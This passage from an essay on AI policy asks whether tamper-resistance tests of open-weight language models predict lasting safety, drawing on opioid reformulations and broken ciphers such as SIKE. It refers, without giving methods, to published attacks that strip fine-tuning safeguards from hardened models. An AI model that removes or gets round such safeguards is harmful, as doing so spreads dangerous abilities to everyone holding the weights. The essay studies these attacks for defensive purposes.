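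A simple calculation shows how a protection can work and still do no good overall. Suppose a share s of the people it deters switch to a substitute that is d times as dangerous. For each person deterred, total harm changes by

sd − 1

times the harm that person would have faced. If two-thirds switch, total harm rises as soon as the substitute is more than 1.5 times as dangerous. Evans and colleagues' finding of one new death for each one prevented corresponds to sd = 1.

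For language models, the substitute is whatever other model the attacker can get. If a developer hardens one open-weight model while an equally capable one remains easy to retrain, most attackers can switch with almost no effort or expense, and both s and d will be close to 1. The robustness score might correctly predict how few people misuse the hardened model, yet total misuse would hardly change. The defence would do more good if the next best model were much weaker, but that depends on what other developers have released, which no test of the hardened model can measure.

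Another opioid, Opana ER, shows that people may also switch to a more dangerous way of using the same drug. Its maker, Endo, reformulated it in 2012 to make misuse harder. In 2013, the FDA decided that the evidence didn't justify describing it as abuse-deterrent. Data collected after the new version went on sale showed that misuse had shifted from snorting towards injecting. In Indiana, where people had injected the drug with shared needles, an HIV outbreak infected more than 180 people. In June 2017, the FDA asked Endo to withdraw Opana ER, and Endo agreed the following month. The FDA had never before sought to remove an opioid from the market because of the consequences of misuse.

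Regulators couldn't reliably predict injecting from an improvement against snorting, much as resistance to fine-tuning didn't protect the hardened models that Kuo and colleagues attacked without any training. The FDA could discover its mistake because treatment centres, hospitals and coroners record drug use and deaths, but doing so still took five years.

### Eleven years without a successful attack

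Cryptographers can rarely prove that a cipher is secure. At best, they can prove that breaking it would be as hard as a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The main evidence of strength is therefore a history of failed attacks. Designers publish every detail except the secret key, other cryptographers try to break the design, and organisations adopt it only after it has survived years of these attempts.

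A competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, gives some idea of how well early survival predicts later survival. In 2017, NIST accepted 69 designs for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who had submitted designs of his own, reviewed them in 2023. By then, cryptographers had broken 33 of the 69 (48%), meaning that at least the smallest proposed version fell short of the minimum security level. They had broken 12 (25%) of the 48 designs that survived the first round, which lasted about a year.

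Surviving a year of public attack was therefore a good sign, but a quarter of the survivors still failed within the next four years. Most fine-tuning defences have had less scrutiny than those survivors had in their first year. Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR in August 2024, and Qi and colleagues published their re-test of it four months later.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys based on a design from 2011, lasted much longer. In July 2022, NIST advanced it to the fourth round of the competition. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered its secret keys on an ordinary computer. The attack broke the version with the lowest security level in less than an hour, and the three stronger versions in about 2, 8 and 20 hours (Sutherland, 2022, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*).

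SIKE's stronger versions were its safety margin. NIST's lowest security level corresponds to guessing a 128-bit key and its highest to guessing a 256-bit key, so breaking the highest with an ordinary computer should have taken about 2¹²⁸ (a 39-digit number) times as much work as breaking the lowest. With the new attack, it took about 20 times as long. The designers had calculated the margin from the attacks they knew, and it gave almost no protection against a different one.

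Experts had little warning. The cryptographer Christopher Peikert, quoted by StatNano (2022), said that serious attacks usually come soon after a design appears or build up gradually, but attacks on SIKE made essentially no progress for 11 to 12 years and then broke it completely. The one hint came in 2017, when Christophe Petit used extra information that this kind of system reveals to break some unusual variants of it, though not SIKE itself. Castryck and Decru used the same information and a theorem from 1997, so part of the unforeseen method was decades old, as with ROCA.

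Losing SIKE mattered more because it used different mathematics from most other candidates. Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) calls the reduced variety a setback, since a single discovery could now affect more of the remaining designs.

### What a record of survival is worth

How much confidence should 11 years without a break have given? The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. If the yearly chance of failure is constant, and every value of it seemed equally likely at the start, then the chance that something which has survived n years will survive m more is

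(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

By 2022, SIKE's underlying design had lasted about 11 years, so its chance of surviving one more was 12/13 and its chance of being broken was 8%. A cipher that has lasted 40 years has a 2.4% chance of failing in the next one. These rough figures ignore everything else cryptographers know about a design, but using them is better than treating a long record as proof of security.

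Calendar years are also a poor measure of how hard people have tried to break a cipher, so the rule makes more sense if a year stands for a fixed amount of skilled effort. Suppose AI lets cryptanalysts do ten years' worth of work in one. The 40-year-old cipher's record then supports a much shorter forecast, because the cipher has to survive ten of the old years in each new one. The chance that it fails during that first year is 10/51, or about 20%.

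The same goes for fine-tuning defences. If attackers can use AI agents to try thousands of variations on an attack, a defence that has survived two years of work by a few research groups might face the same amount of work again within weeks.

### The discoveries of December 2026

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they did not publish their methods or name the algorithms.

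Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid and confirmed that it concerns algorithms in use. He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He also said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

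The companies likewise see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They now plan to move to those standards themselves in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. NIST (2026) urged other organisations to speed up too and said it was urgent to reconsider its projections for older cryptography. It plans to retire the older algorithms sooner but hasn't set new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

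NIST's statement also expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, but in response to different research. On November 30, Anthropic had published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of those standards. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. A panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes the standards use, the algorithm would need more computing than known attacks. Whitehouse and the two companies all describe the weaknesses in current cryptography as separate from this work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an earlier discovery that was also separate. This attack, found with an AI model, significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, but doesn't affect any system in use.

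We can't yet judge how wrong earlier confidence in the affected algorithms was. A weakness may make an attack easy, or it may reduce the computation required from an impossible amount to one that only governments could manage. Whitehouse's remarks suggest something closer to the second. But a new kind of attacker found these weaknesses, and if they have always existed, every earlier attempt to find them failed.

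OpenAI and Anthropic defend their search for weaknesses by arguing that ciphers earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The argument applies equally to fine-tuning defences, but a successful attack can be harder to remedy. Organisations can replace a broken candidate cipher such as SIKE before relying on it. Researchers who break the safeguard of a model that people have already downloaded also show attackers what to do, and the developer cannot fix the copies.

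### Products that nobody can recall

All these tests have been wrong at some point, but in most cases someone could limit the damage. A safe's owner can change the lock. Estonia suspended and updated its cards, Endo withdrew Opana ER, and internet companies are replacing their ciphers. If a product can be replaced, its test only has to be right for as long as the replacement takes. The panel that assessed the lattice results recommended designing systems so that operators can swap out a broken cipher quickly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

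For an open-weight model, the safeguard has to last as long as the model is worth attacking. Suppose a protection has an 8% chance of failing each year, as Laplace's rule gave for SIKE. An organisation that could replace it within a year might accept that risk, but over ten years the chance of failure is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The risk from any one model may shrink as attackers turn to newer ones, but its dangerous abilities remain in the file.

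Cryptographers do face one problem of this kind. A spy can record encrypted messages today and keep them until someone breaks the cipher, and switching to a better cipher later does nothing for messages already recorded. Michele Mosca, a specialist in quantum computing, put the condition for avoiding this into a simple inequality:

x + y < z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the switch to a new cipher takes, and z is the time until someone can break the old one. If a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and the switch takes 5, the old cipher has to hold for more than 25 years. The developer of an open-weight model can act only at release, so the safeguard has to outlast the period in which the model could add to the harm that attackers can already do. If the developer can't defend an estimate of that period, or of how long the safeguard will hold, a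 good test result isn't enough to justify the release.

Within these limits, language model developers can still learn from the practices of the four fields. A developer could copy the form of the TL-15 rating and report, for example, that three outside teams with 1,000 processor-hours each failed to raise a model's harm score above 0.2 using any method public on a given date. That would be more informative than saying the model is tamper-resistant. It would still support a narrower conclusion than a safe's rating does, because an attacker who removes a model's safeguards once can give the altered copy to everyone, while a burglar has to break into each safe separately.

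Such a result should also have an expiry date. Buyers of certified chips can insist on a current certificate. Similarly, a hosting company could refuse to offer a model whose last test was too old, and a business could stop using it. An attacker would keep using the model, so reassessment would mainly help developers decide what to release next, by showing how quickly earlier safeguards lost their value.

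The OxyContin reformulation depended on the old tablets running out. Purdue stopped shipping them as the new ones went on sale, and people used up the remaining supply. Open-weight developers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so hardening works best in the first version of a model that has a dangerous new ability, before an unprotected copy exists.
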